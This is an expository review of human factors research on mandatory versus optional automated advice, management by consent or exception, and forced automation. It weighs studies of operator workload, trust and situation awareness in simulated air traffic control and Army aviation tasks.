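# Mandatory and optional automated advice: effects on operator performance, workload and trust

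## What it means to require or merely offer automated advice

Automated advice is a recommendation from a machine to a person, such as a new heading for a ship, a forecast of next month's sales or a command to climb away from another aircraft. Whoever introduces such a system into a workplace must also decide whether the person may ignore the advice, the person must follow it, or the machine acts on its own. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, have argued since the 1970s about how much of that choice should stay with the human operator. They use "automation" broadly, and the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines it as any device or system that does, fully or in part, what a human operator used to do.

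### One recommendation, five arrangements

An operator in the control room of a nuclear power plant might have to respond to a burst tube in a steam generator, a vessel in which hot water from the reactor turns a separate supply of water into steam. At one point in the seven-step emergency procedure, the coolant flow in a particular pipe has to stop. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) divides this task into sending the command to close a valve, operating the valve and then checking its state, each of which a person or machine must do. In this example, a computer has analysed the readings and recommended closing the valve.

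Suppose an automated system recommends that a plant operator close a valve. If the advice is optional, the recommendation appears on a screen, and she may close the valve, try something else or wait for another reading. Under management by consent, the computer offers to close the valve and does so once she approves. Under management by exception, the computer tells her that it will close the valve in, say, ten seconds, and does so unless she vetoes the action in time. Mandatory advice looks the same on screen as optional advice, but the plant's rules require her to close the valve. With forced automation, the computer closes the valve without her agreement, and she finds out afterwards, if at all.

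Under both consent and exception, the machine does the work and the person can stop it. They differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, as often happens in an emergency because she is busy with something else. The valve then stays open under consent and closes under exception. Inagaki describes a ground collision system for combat aircraft that works on a principle similar to exception. It warns the pilot to pull up, and flies the manoeuvre itself if the pilot does not respond.

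A veto also has to come at the right moment. An operator who vetoes at once has little evidence that the machine is wrong, but may run out of time if she waits for more. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, examined this dilemma with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using a proposed air traffic system that would make the controller a manager of exceptions.

In *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent to both management by exception and full automation, and the reason they gave most often was control. Their preference moved towards management by exception when time pressure and workload were high and the task was not very critical. The survey cannot show whether pilots fly better under the arrangement they prefer.

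### Levels of automation

The usual scale for comparing such arrangements has ten levels of automation and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The table below sets the five arrangements beside the simplified version of the scale that Inagaki reprints.

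| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Manual work |
| 2–3 | Lists all the possible actions, or a shortlist | Optional advice, in a loose form |
| 4 | Recommends one action | Optional advice and mandatory advice |
| 5 | Carries out that action once the person approves | Management by consent |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Management by exception |
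| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always (7), on request (8) or at the computer's discretion (9) | Forced automation |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Forced automation |

Inagaki argues that humans keep final authority up to level 5, where nothing happens without a human decision, but not from level 6 upwards. Many designers hold that humans should always keep final authority, a principle they call human-centred automation. Inagaki thinks this too sweeping and gives the valve as one example. He and two colleagues simulated the job at levels 5, 6 and 7. Level 6 gave the shortest expected time to finish and level 7 the lowest workload, so the best level depended on which of these the designer wanted to minimise. No real operators took part, and the workload figures came from a software model of mental demand, so the result is weak evidence of how people would behave.

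Optional and mandatory advice share a row in the table, which limits the scale's usefulness here. The ten levels describe what the computer does, but not whether an employer or regulator requires the operator to follow its advice. Inagaki therefore puts aircraft collision warnings, a standard example of mandatory advice, at level 4, the same level as a suggestion that the operator may ignore.

The word "mandatory" causes a related problem, because researchers apply it both to advice that a person must carry out and to automation that takes over whether or not the person agrees. Both remove a choice from the operator, but forced automation also removes the work. To distinguish them, we can use the four classes of function that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) say a system can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Mandatory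 advice automates the selection and leaves the action to the person. The operator must still find the control, work the valve and confirm that the flow has stopped, and she may well check the readings too, even though she has to follow the advice. Forced automation works the valve for her, and she may know less about its state as a result.

The two arrangements ought to affect workload differently. If an experiment finds that "mandatory automation" made the work easier, the most likely explanation may be that the machine did some of it, in which case the result would not show how obligation affects workload. A clean test of obligation would keep the machine's share of the work, its recommendation and the controls the same, and vary only whether operators may refuse the recommendation.

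A change in who controls a task can also be mandatory or optional, just as a single action can. O'Hara and Higgins, writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describe adaptive automation as a real-time change in the degree of automation, which is how much of the work, from gathering information to acting, the system does. Conditions such as poor task performance or high operator workload trigger the change. The computer can then suggest that the operator hand over a task, or it can take the task itself. Inagaki regards who decides on the switch as one of the most crucial questions in designing these systems.

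### What researchers measure

Compliance means following a recommendation, prompt or warning. Reliance means leaving a task to the automation. Experimenters can measure both from a log of the operator's actions, though they do not all count the same things. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave 17 US Army aviators four simultaneous tasks in a simulated cockpit, with automation available for each. They counted switching the automation on after a prompt as compliance, and switching it on unprompted as delegation. They measured reliance as the total time the automation stayed on. Complying in that experiment meant accepting help, whereas for the operator at the valve it would mean doing what the screen recommends.

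Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach his or her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. The aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues completed a six-item questionnaire on their general propensity to trust automation before they began, and a 12-item checklist of trust and distrust after each trial. Other researchers infer trust from behaviour, on the assumption that people use what they trust. But neither of the aviators' questionnaires predicted how long they left the automation on. With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, so the finding does not prove that trust and use are unrelated, but it is a good reason not to infer one from the other. When advice is mandatory, people must comply even if they distrust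 it, so their compliance is poor evidence of trust.

Workload is the mental demand a task places on the operator. The most common instrument for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate a finished task for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own success. Ratings given afterwards depend on memory, so some experimenters also ask during the task; Ranes and colleagues showed a sliding scale on screen several times per trial. Another method adds a second, less important task and treats worse performance on it as a sign that the main task has used up the operator's attention. Heart rate and pupil size can be recorded continuously without questioning the operator. Inagaki notes that they are useful in supervisory jobs, where the operator may do very little that an observer could time or count. He also warns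 that sensing devices can be expensive or react to small local fluctuations, and that some operators will not welcome constant monitoring.

Situation awareness has three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. To measure it, experimenters stop the simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask the operator questions, such as which valves are open, whether the pressure is rising and whether it will pass the limit within a minute. They then score the answers against the true state of the simulation. These probes test knowledge directly, but they interrupt the work. Eye tracking avoids the interruption and can show whether an operator looked at the pressure gauge before following the advice on the screen, though she may have looked without taking anything in. Ranes and colleagues recorded gaze but left it out of their published analysis.

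Perceived control is the operator's sense that the outcome, or the use of the automation, is up to them. Experimenters can ask participants to rate how far they felt in charge, or to give reasons for a preference, as in the pilot survey. Perceived control may not match actual authority. An operator with a ten-second veto may feel that she has no authority, while one who approves every proposal without reading it may feel fully in charge. Experimenters who vary only the formal rule therefore have to measure both authority and perceived control, because they cannot assume that the two changed by the same amount.

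### Misuse and disuse

*Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) introduced the field's terms for problems in how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator trusts the machine too much, fails to monitor it or lets it bias her decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. When a danger is rare, many warnings will be false even if the detector is quite good, and people learn to disregard them.

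Lee and See report that when the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also report that some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

A mandate counters disuse. If the mill's managers had required operators to leave the controllers on, nobody could have rejected them, at least not openly. But a mandate also requires misuse when the machine is wrong, because operators must follow it anyway. Parasuraman and Riley defined "use" as the *voluntary* activation or disengagement of automation, so an operator under a strict mandate falls outside their scheme, and responsibility for a bad fit between person and machine moves to whoever wrote the rule. A badly judged mandate would be similar to what they call abuse,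 their fourth term, in which designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the effect on human performance.

### When discretion pays

Whether the benefit of less disuse outweighs the harm of more misuse depends on how often the machine is right and how well people choose when to override it. Three probabilities describe this trade-off. Let *r* be the probability that a recommendation is right, *e* the probability that the operator overrides a recommendation when it is right, and *s* the probability that the operator takes the correct action when the recommendation is wrong.

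An operator who follows every recommendation is right exactly as often as the machine, so strict following has an accuracy of *r*. An operator with a free choice can succeed by leaving right advice alone, which has probability *r*(1 − *e*), or by rescuing wrong advice, which has probability (1 − *r*)*s*. Free choice therefore has an accuracy of

*r*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *r*)*s*.

Subtracting *r* leaves (1 − *r*)*s* − *re*, the rescues minus the spoiled successes. Free choice wins only if (1 − *r*)*s* exceeds *re*.

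Suppose the machine is right nine times in ten (*r* = 0.9) and the operator catches and corrects half of its errors (*s* = 0.5). In 1,000 recommendations, the machine makes 100 errors and she corrects 50. If she wrongly overrides 4 per cent of the 900 correct recommendations, she introduces 36 errors, and accuracy rises from 0.9 to 0.914. If she wrongly overrides 10 per cent, she introduces 90 errors, and accuracy falls to 0.86. The break-even rate of wrong overrides, *e*, is about 0.056, or one correct recommendation in 18. Above that rate, her interventions reduce accuracy even though she corrects half of the machine's errors.

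The operator's margin for error shrinks quickly as machines improve. With *s* still at 0.5 and a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time, free choice wins as long as the operator wrongly overrides less than about 21 per cent of the good advice. When the machine is right 99 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about one good recommendation in 200. In general, free choice wins only if the ratio of *s* to *e* exceeds the odds that the advice is right, which are nine to one when *r* = 0.9. Overriding at random therefore always loses if the machine is right more than half the time. Discretion has value only to the extent that operators can tell bad advice from good, so an experiment has to report good and bad overrides separately before we can judge whether operators should have been allowed to override the system.

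The two error rates correspond roughly to Parasuraman and Riley's terms disuse, which raises *e*, and misuse, which lowers *s*. The formula also covers management by consent and management by exception, although the numbers will probably differ. Under management by exception, the operator has to act to veto the default but not to accept it, so one would expect fewer overrides of both kinds than under management by consent.

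The rule counts only right and wrong outcomes, so it leaves out factors such as time. Inagaki analysed the case of a pilot whose engine seems to fail during the takeoff roll. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a critical speed and take off if it is above that speed, but has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide and begin to brake. In Inagaki's mathematical model, which allowed for false alerts and hesitant pilots, the pilot should have authority well below the critical speed, and the computer should have it very close to that speed if the pilot might hesitate. Inagaki also considered a display that would simply advise "Go" or "Abort". In experiments, he and two colleagues found that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority could pass between person and computer.

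Some errors also do more harm than others. If *G* is the harm that a rescue prevents and *L* the harm that a spoiled recommendation causes, free choice does better only if (1 − *r*)*sG* exceeds *reL*. If a missed machine error is ten times as harmful as a needless override, the break-even value of *e* in the worked example rises from about 0.056 to about 0.56. The operator could then wrongly override half of the machine's correct recommendations and free choice would still do better. If a needless override is ten times as harmful as a missed error, the break-even value falls to about 0.0056.

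Checking each recommendation also leaves a person with less attention for other work. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse as saying that people need help most when they have the least capacity to deal with the helper, and that someone with the capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably have done the task with little or no aid. A mandate spares the operator some of this checking, a benefit that the accuracy formula leaves out.

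A person's *e* and *s* can also change. Inagaki lists loss of manual skill, lapses of vigilance and loss of situation awareness among the likely results of keeping automation permanently at a high level. An operator who has followed automated instructions for a year may therefore catch fewer errors than at the start, and a comparison made in a single afternoon would not detect the decline. Motivation also affects *e* and *s*. In one laboratory study that Inagaki cites, people who had grown tired while handling several tasks became less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

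## Suggested and mandated changes of control in simulated air traffic control

Adaptive automation requires a decision about when a task should pass from the person to the computer and back. From the late 1990s, the human factors researcher David Kaber and several colleagues ran laboratory experiments in which a computer suggested or required these changes of control. Most participants were students playing simplified games based on air traffic control, so the results may not hold for professional controllers.

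### A gauge as the trigger

Kaber and Jennifer Riley reported an early comparison in the conference volume *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (Scerbo and Mouloua, 1999). Their participants worked at two screens. On one, coloured squares moved towards the centre of a radar-like display, and participants had to remove each square before it reached the centre or hit another. The other screen showed a second task, which measured workload. Participants had to press a key to bring a gauge's pointer back whenever it drifted out of the acceptable range.

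Kaber and Riley recruited ten students and used data from four of them to decide when the computer should advise a change of control. For the other six, the computer displayed a message to automate the main task whenever a participant's gauge score fell more than 20 per cent below their score in practice. When the score recovered, it displayed a message to return to manual control. One group had to obey the messages, while the other could ignore them. Participants in both groups made the change themselves, so the groups differed almost only in whether the advice was mandatory.

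The table gives the statistical tests. *F* compares the variation due to a condition with the variation between people, and *p* is the probability of an *F* at least as large as the one observed if the condition made no difference.

| Comparison | Removing squares | Monitoring the gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Automated against manual control | *F* = 359.11, *p* = 0.0001 | *F* = 11.34, *p* = 0.028 |
| Mandate against suggestion | *F* = 1.32, *p* = 0.315 | *F* = 8.56, *p* = 0.043 |
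| Whether the effect of the mandate differed between automated and manual control | *F* = 32.97, *p* = 0.005 | *F* = 78.29, *p* = 0.0009 |

Both groups removed more squares with automation than by hand. Overall, the number removed did not differ significantly between the groups, but during manual control the mandated group removed significantly more than the group that received suggestions. The mandated group also caught more gauge drifts while the automation was on, which Kaber and Riley interpreted as a sign of lower workload.

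They attribute the difference in manual control to the effort of weighing suggestions. People in the suggestion group often disagreed with the computer about when to automate, and may have kept wondering whether to switch instead of watching the squares. The mandate group could leave that decision to the computer.

Both findings have other possible explanations. The messages appeared on the gauge screen, so participants who had to obey them had more reason to watch it. Kaber and Riley suggest that this is why the mandated group caught more drifts. If so, the gauge is a doubtful measure of workload here. The manual periods may also have differed between the groups. Participants in the mandated group had to give up manual control as soon as their gauge score dropped, which would tend to leave them with easier manual periods. Those who were free to ignore the message could have continued by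 hand through harder ones. The study also tested only six people, so both results are weak evidence.

The suggestion group also seemed more willing to accept automation than to give it up. Kaber and Riley think its members took a suggestion to automate as confirmation of what they already wanted, and saw no need for manual control even when the computer recommended it. This troubled the researchers because people who leave a task to a computer may not notice that they are losing track of it.

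### Suggestion and mandate across four functions

In a larger study that Kaber also supervised, *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, Clamann (2003) tested whether the better arrangement depends on which part of the work the computer takes over. Forty inexperienced participants did a simulated air traffic control task while monitoring a gauge, and their gauge performance again triggered the changes of control. Each participant worked with automation of one of the four functions described by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, or with no automation. Everyone completed one trial with suggested changes and one with mandated changes.

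Clamann expected mandates to suit information analysis and decision-making. These functions already demand a lot of thought, and considering a suggestion would add to the load. For acquiring information and carrying out actions, he expected people to do better with some control over the change.

*Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002), a closely related experiment on which Clamann also worked, shows what automating each function can involve. Participants saw the radar screen only through a small window, which they moved around to find aircraft. They then clicked once to establish contact with an aircraft and again to clear it for landing, a process that took at least 30 seconds. The table lists the experiment's forms of automation alongside Clamann's predictions.

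| Function | What the automation did in the experiment by Kaber and colleagues | Arrangement that Clamann expected to work better |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Moved the window across the screen and, if asked, locked on to aircraft | Suggestion |
| Analysing information | Listed the aircraft with their speed, distance and risk of collision | Mandate |
| Making decisions | Listed the aircraft in the order in which to clear them | Mandate |
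| Carrying out actions | Issued the clearance after a single click | Suggestion |

Clamann's prediction failed. During automated periods, participants performed significantly better when the computer had suggested automation than when it had mandated it, and Clamann found no evidence that this depended on which function was automated. Participants also did better with automated information acquisition than with automated decision-making. But each of the five conditions had only about eight of the 40 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in how well mandates suited each function.

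The advantage of suggestion during automated periods also has more than one possible explanation. People who can refuse automation will presumably accept it when it seems useful, which would be a real benefit of choice. But if they refused it in the most difficult minutes, those minutes would count as manual control, and average performance under automation would rise even if performance over the whole trial was no better. It would be fairer to compare performance over the whole trial, including both manual and automated minutes.

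It also matters who makes a mandated change. In the experiment by Kaber and colleagues, all changes were mandatory and happened without warning or any action by the participants. When the gauge score fell one standard deviation below a participant's average in training, a signal sounded in the experimenter's earpiece, and the experimenter switched the automation on from a laptop. When the score rose to one standard deviation above the average, the experimenter switched it off. This was forced automation, whereas Kaber and Riley's participants received an instruction and carried it out themselves. If Clamann's mandated changes also happened without the participant's involvement, his comparison and Kaber and Riley's tested different things, and they conflict less than they first appear to.

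Kaber and colleagues found that people adapted better to changes in automation when it handled information acquisition and action than when it handled analysis and decision-making. This fits Clamann's result for acquisition and decision-making, but participants with the decision aid had to follow its instructions as well as accept when it appeared. Their difficulties might therefore have come from automating the decision, from having to obey, or from both.

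Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, gave eight participants all four forms of automation and a manual condition. They stopped each trial three times to ask about the aircraft on the screen. Participants perceived the situation best when the automation helped them acquire information by briefly showing each aircraft's route and destination. They did worse on the gauge task when they had the analysis or decision aid. The automation stayed on while the gauge score was low, so an aid that took a lot of reading could have prolonged its own use. The automated periods were longer with the decision aid than with the other forms.

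### Support after a poor decision

A low gauge score shows that a person is already busy. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) at Delft University of Technology tried to step in earlier, by looking for decisions that would create more work later. In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, 18 students and staff members had to keep simulated aircraft at least five nautical miles apart by changing their headings. They had some experience of air traffic control from courses and earlier experiments, but none was a professional controller.

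After each heading change, the computer checked whether the participant had created new conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close within five minutes. It compared the result with the four alternatives of turning either of the two aircraft left or right. If the participant's choice added more conflicts than the best alternative, the computer counted it as "self-complicating". Support came on after one, two or three such decisions, depending on the condition, and stayed on for 30 seconds.

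While support was on, the computer recommended a heading for one of the aircraft in a conflict. The participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject the advice, and if they did neither, the computer carried it out. Participants did not control when support began, but they could veto each recommendation, as in management by exception. IJtsma and colleagues varied how readily support came on but always allowed the veto, so their experiment shows how participants used it but does not compare suggestions with mandates.

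Participants accepted about 85 per cent of the recommendations. Support that began after a single poor decision was active 24 per cent of the time and significantly reduced the number of new conflicts compared with working unaided. But participants with this support still created about eight new conflicts on average, compared with three in a fully automatic run. IJtsma and colleagues attribute most of the difference to rejected advice.

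A mandate would have done better on that measure. But a predicted conflict can still be resolved before aircraft lose separation, and participants sometimes created such conflicts on purpose. They turned an aircraft to solve an urgent problem, knowing this put it on course for another conflict, and planned to turn it again later. The computer treated each turn as final, so it counted some of these plans as mistakes. Aircraft lost separation only once in the supported and unsupported trials, after a participant in the most frequently supported condition had rejected a recommendation. One event is not enough to judge whether participants were right to reject recommendations as often as they did.

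Total workload ratings on the NASA-TLX showed no clear pattern. With more frequent support, participants rated mental demand slightly lower but effort and frustration higher, and several complained that the advice interfered with their plans. They also rated the system slightly less acceptable and followed a slightly smaller share of its recommendations. Neither fall was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract lists lower acceptance among its findings. The paper reports no significant increase in frustration either, so the complaints are better evidence of it than the ratings. IJtsma and colleagues expect such advice to frustrate professional controllers more, because professionals would have more elaborate plans.

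### The cost of answering and the cost of interruption

The Delft experiment also roughly measured the work of answering advice. More frequent support led participants to make fewer heading changes, but when IJtsma and colleagues included clicks to accept or reject recommendations, the total number of actions stayed about the same or rose slightly. The support replaced some of the work of steering aircraft with answering messages. Some of this added work was avoidable, because a participant who agreed with a recommendation could have let the 15 seconds run out, though she would still have had to read it.

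When a change of control is imposed, the operator does not have to respond to a suggestion, but she does have to notice that her job has changed. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, studied this with 17 undergraduates who controlled the water levels in two simulated reservoirs while watching a set of gauges. Either the participant or the computer could automate the gauges. Participants controlled the reservoirs about equally well whoever initiated the change. But when the computer initiated it, they made proportionally more mode errors, meaning that they responded to the gauges by hand while the gauges were automated. These errors were particularly common when the computer also decided when to return the gauges to manual control.

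In a second experiment, Montgomery had the computer signal when a change of control was due, and the participant made the change. Participants made proportionally fewer mode errors this way than when the computer switched the automation on and they only had to switch it off. This suggests that designers can let the computer decide the timing and still avoid some confusion by having the person make the change. Mandatory advice may therefore have an advantage over forced automation, even when the person can't refuse either one.

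Getting a task back can be difficult too. In the experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants who had used the decision aid during automated periods landed fewer aircraft safely when working by hand than those who had been given help with acquiring or analysing information. Perry and colleagues suggest that these participants needed time to start finding conflicts for themselves again. A computer that imposes frequent changes would make people go through this readjustment repeatedly.

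The timing of an imposed change can matter as much as the fact that it is imposed. In another chapter of the volume edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn divided 24 pilots into three groups for an hour of simulated flight. The first group received help with steering when workload was high and took over engine monitoring when it was low. The second had the same changes at the opposite times, and the third had no changes. The first group's well-timed changes improved performance on all three tasks and lowered the pilots' workload ratings. The second group's badly timed changes gave no significant benefit over no changes. All the changes were imposed, with a clear warning, so imposing them did not in itself stop the well-timed ones from helping.

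The right to refuse a change of control is most useful when the computer's timing is poor. Suppose that an operator takes two seconds to answer a suggestion, and that after a badly timed change she needs 20 seconds to work out what has happened and return to her plan. If she refuses only badly timed changes, suggestions save time overall when she refuses more than one in ten. If only one in 50 is badly timed, answering the suggestions takes more time than the refusals save. This calculation leaves out the harm of refusing a change she needed, and a busy operator may well be worse at telling needed changes from badly timed ones. It also treats the two seconds as equally disruptive whenever they occur, although the computer sends its suggestions when she is busiest.

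One way to avoid both drawbacks is to let operators change the automation whenever they like, without prompting. The evidence is mixed. In a simulation of a highly automated industrial process, 36 participants worked for four hours, partly in loud noise. Some chose the level of automation themselves, while for others the computer changed it in response to events or their performance. No arrangement clearly led to the best performance, but the participants who chose for themselves managed the system more actively.

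Operators who are free to choose may also never ask for help. In a small trial reported in the volume edited by Scerbo and Mouloua, Morgan, Cook and Corbridge let two naval officers and two civilians assign incoming threats to a computer in a simulated air defence task. Both officers and one civilian used the computer, did better than when they worked entirely by hand, and said it gave them more time to assess the situation. The other civilian assigned nothing to it because he thought he could do the job better himself, and he performed no better than without the option. Four people are too few to show how common such refusal is, but a mandate would at least have made him try the computer.

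## Army aviators with voluntary and forced automation

Professional pilots are a better test of forced automation than students, because they already use automation at work and have habits and opinions about it. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues compared voluntary and forced automation in 24 qualified Army aviators, who had flown about 2,590 hours on average (*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory technical report, November 2025).

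### The tasks and the trigger

The aviators did four tasks at once on one screen. They pressed joystick buttons to put out lights, moved the joystick to keep a drifting circle on a square, and switched pumps on and off to keep two draining fuel tanks near a target level. They also listened for their call sign and tuned a radio as the message instructed. The program scored each task out of 100.

An on-screen switch handed each task to the automation, which was deliberately imperfect. Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024) explain in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* that the experimenter chooses a target score and the automation delays or degrades its responses to match it. If each light has a five-second limit and the target is 80, the automation puts the light out after one second. For the aviators, the target was 85 for the tracking task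 and 80 for the other three, about what a novice would score or slightly better, so handing over every task was not always the best choice.

A workload model determined when control should change. The researchers had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of the tasks, and the program looked up the current score as events unfolded. It could also project workload five seconds ahead because it had the list of coming events. If the score passed an upper limit, the program selected the task whose automation would reduce modelled workload the most. If the score fell below a lower limit, it selected a task to return to the aviator. The model did not account for how the individual aviator was coping.

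In voluntary blocks, the switch for the chosen task turned red to suggest automating it or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided what to do. In forced blocks, the program made the change itself. The aviator could not undo the change, and could not automate or take back any other task. The experiment therefore compared forced automation with optional advice about who should do a task, and did not test mandatory advice.

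Vogl and colleagues also varied the display. The sparse version showed only the switches. The detailed version added a panel showing the modelled workload, the two limits and some settings for how the automation made its decisions. Each aviator worked for ten minutes in each of the four combinations, in varying order.

In voluntary blocks, the aviators could refuse a suggestion, automate a task that the program had not suggested, or take a task back early. Forced blocks locked every switch, which removed all three freedoms, and any of them might explain a better result. A better-controlled experiment would leave the switches free in both conditions and impose only the changes that the model triggered. Another could record one aviator's choices and impose them on a second, so that both had the same automation at the same moments.

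### The evidence behind the predictions

Vogl and colleagues predicted that voluntary control would lower workload, improve situation awareness and raise trust. As evidence that forced changes raise workload and damage trust, they cite *Human–Agent Teaming for Multirobot Control* (Chen and Barnes, 2014). That paper is a literature review covering the supervision of several robots, trust, situation awareness, individual differences and how to keep decisions in human hands. Vogl and colleagues cite it as though it had tested voluntary and forced automation with operators of unmanned aircraft. If the finding appears in the review, it comes from another study, which they do not identify. They also cite an experiment by Ruff and colleagues (2002) on supervising several unmanned aircraft.

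Their other main source is a review from their own laboratory, *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024). The reviewers narrowed 2,555 search results, about half of them duplicates, to 13 articles that had applied adaptive automation in aviation. They found the systems too different to compare directly, so they collected 40 design recommendations from the articles and used their own judgement to condense them into ten. One of the ten is to keep manual intervention available to pilots.

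That recommendation gives only limited support to the idea that pilots should approve every change. Some of the advice behind it concerns overriding failed automation. Other advice, from a study of simulated lunar landings, is to restore manual control periodically to keep the operator alert, which might well mean returning tasks to people who had not asked for them. The review is a reasonable guide to what designers recommend, but it does not estimate how much better people perform when they can refuse a change.

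### Workload and task scores

The table gives the average results on the measures most relevant to the comparison. The last column gives the *p*-value for voluntary versus forced control, adjusted for the number of measures Vogl and colleagues tested. The three awareness scores range from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Sparse display, forced | Sparse display, voluntary | Detailed display, forced | Detailed display, voluntary | *p* |
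|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 | .490 |
| Workload rated during the task, 1 to 10 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.2 | .206 |
| Radio score, out of 100 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 | < .001 |
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 | .020 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 | < .001 |
| Projection (foreseeing what comes next) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 | .760 |
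| Rated trust in the automation's performance, 1 to 7 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | .404 |
| Share of time with automation on | 6% | 15% | 14% | 9% | .475 |
| Gaze at the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% | .049 |

Voluntary and forced control did not differ significantly in their overall effect on workload (*p* = .205). Average NASA-TLX ratings were all between 59.9 and 62.2, and neither pupil size nor heart rate variability differed significantly. A combined analysis suggested that the effect of control on workload depended on the display (*p* = .006), but no single workload measure showed this after correction. If answering suggestions increased workload, or takeovers reduced it, the effect was too small to detect with 24 participants.

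The averages may hide differences between individuals. The standard deviation of the aviators' modelled workload was 1.2 to 1.6 points in forced blocks but more than 8 points in voluntary blocks, although the voluntary average was only two to four points higher. Most aviators presumably kept their modelled workload near the limits, while a few ignored the suggestions and let it rise. Forced automation would then matter mainly for those few and would barely change the group average.

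Voluntary control had a large advantage over forced automation on the radio task but no significant advantage on the other three. Part of the radio advantage could come from how well the automation performed that task. Aviators averaged only about 44 on it in forced blocks, while the automation scored about 80, so they had the most to gain by handing over the radio. In forced blocks, the program chose tasks by how much modelled workload automating them would remove, and it may often have automated a different task. In voluntary blocks, an aviator could switch the radio to automatic whenever a message began.

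That could account for the whole advantage only if the aviators used the automation very selectively. If they scored 44 by hand, the automation would have had to answer about 70 per cent of the messages to raise the average to 69, the mean for the voluntary blocks. But it was on for only about 12 per cent of the time in those blocks.

A companion study from the same laboratory, by Ranes and colleagues, suggests that few aviators work this way. Its aviators used a version of the same program and switched automation on unprompted for the fuel task in 59 of 68 trials and for tracking in 51, but for the radio in only 25. If the aviators in the later experiment had similar habits, many of them automated the fuel or tracking task and had more attention left for the radio, which would be a real benefit of choosing for oneself. Vogl and colleagues do not report how long each task was automated, information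 that would help to separate the two explanations.

### What the aviators knew

Vogl and colleagues paused the simulation at intervals to question the aviators about it. Comprehension was much better in voluntary blocks, which the researchers take as evidence that people keep track of a system better when they control the changes. However, one of the comprehension questions was which tasks had been automated during the previous round. Aviators who had made the changes themselves would know the answer, and those who had automated nothing would find the question even easier. In forced blocks, aviators had to notice each change while doing something else.

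Knowing which tasks are automated matters, as the mode errors in Montgomery's reservoir experiment showed. But this knowledge is narrow, and it is little evidence that the aviators understood, for example, why a tank was running low. Vogl and colleagues could test their broader claim by scoring the comprehension questions separately and leaving out the one about automation.

Aviators showed better perception under forced control, when they did not control the switches between manual and automated operation. They were better at reporting what was currently on the screen, such as which lights were on. They also looked back at the tracking task more often in forced blocks, which Vogl and colleagues had decided in advance to count as a sign of awareness. They may have looked back more because people check the screen more when they cannot tell when a task will switch. Vogl and colleagues write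 that aviators looked back more often under voluntary control, but their own averages show the reverse.

Four awareness measures differed significantly between voluntary and forced control, and two of them favoured forced control. The two that favoured voluntary control were aviators' knowledge of what the automation had been doing and how evenly they spread their gaze over the task areas. Aviators' own ratings of their awareness did not differ. The evidence that voluntary control helped aviators know what the automation had been doing is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improved their awareness in general.

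A more basic problem is that Vogl and colleagues' conclusions about the display contradict their own table of averages. They conclude that the detailed display increased workload and that the sparse display helped aviators foresee what came next, and they recommend a sparse display with voluntary control as the default. But in the table, aviators with the detailed display scored higher on the lights task and on a measure of multitasking efficiency, the only two workload measures on which the displays differed significantly. They also scored higher on projection, the measure of foreseeing what comes next, with 0.54 and 0.72 against 0.21 and 0.36 for the sparse display. Either the table or the interpretation must be wrong. The comparison between voluntary and forced control does not depend on which display was better, but the inconsistency is large enough to justify checking the data before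 anyone designs a cockpit based on the recommendation.

### Self-started and prompted automation

Ranes and colleagues' study shows when aviators accept help that they are free to refuse, though it had no forced condition. In each of four five-minute trials, a prompt appeared if the score on a task fell below a threshold. Aviators were more likely to follow prompts when their workload was higher. Their average workload rating was 20.8 where they followed prompts and 15.9 where they did not. The task that the prompt concerned made no significant difference.

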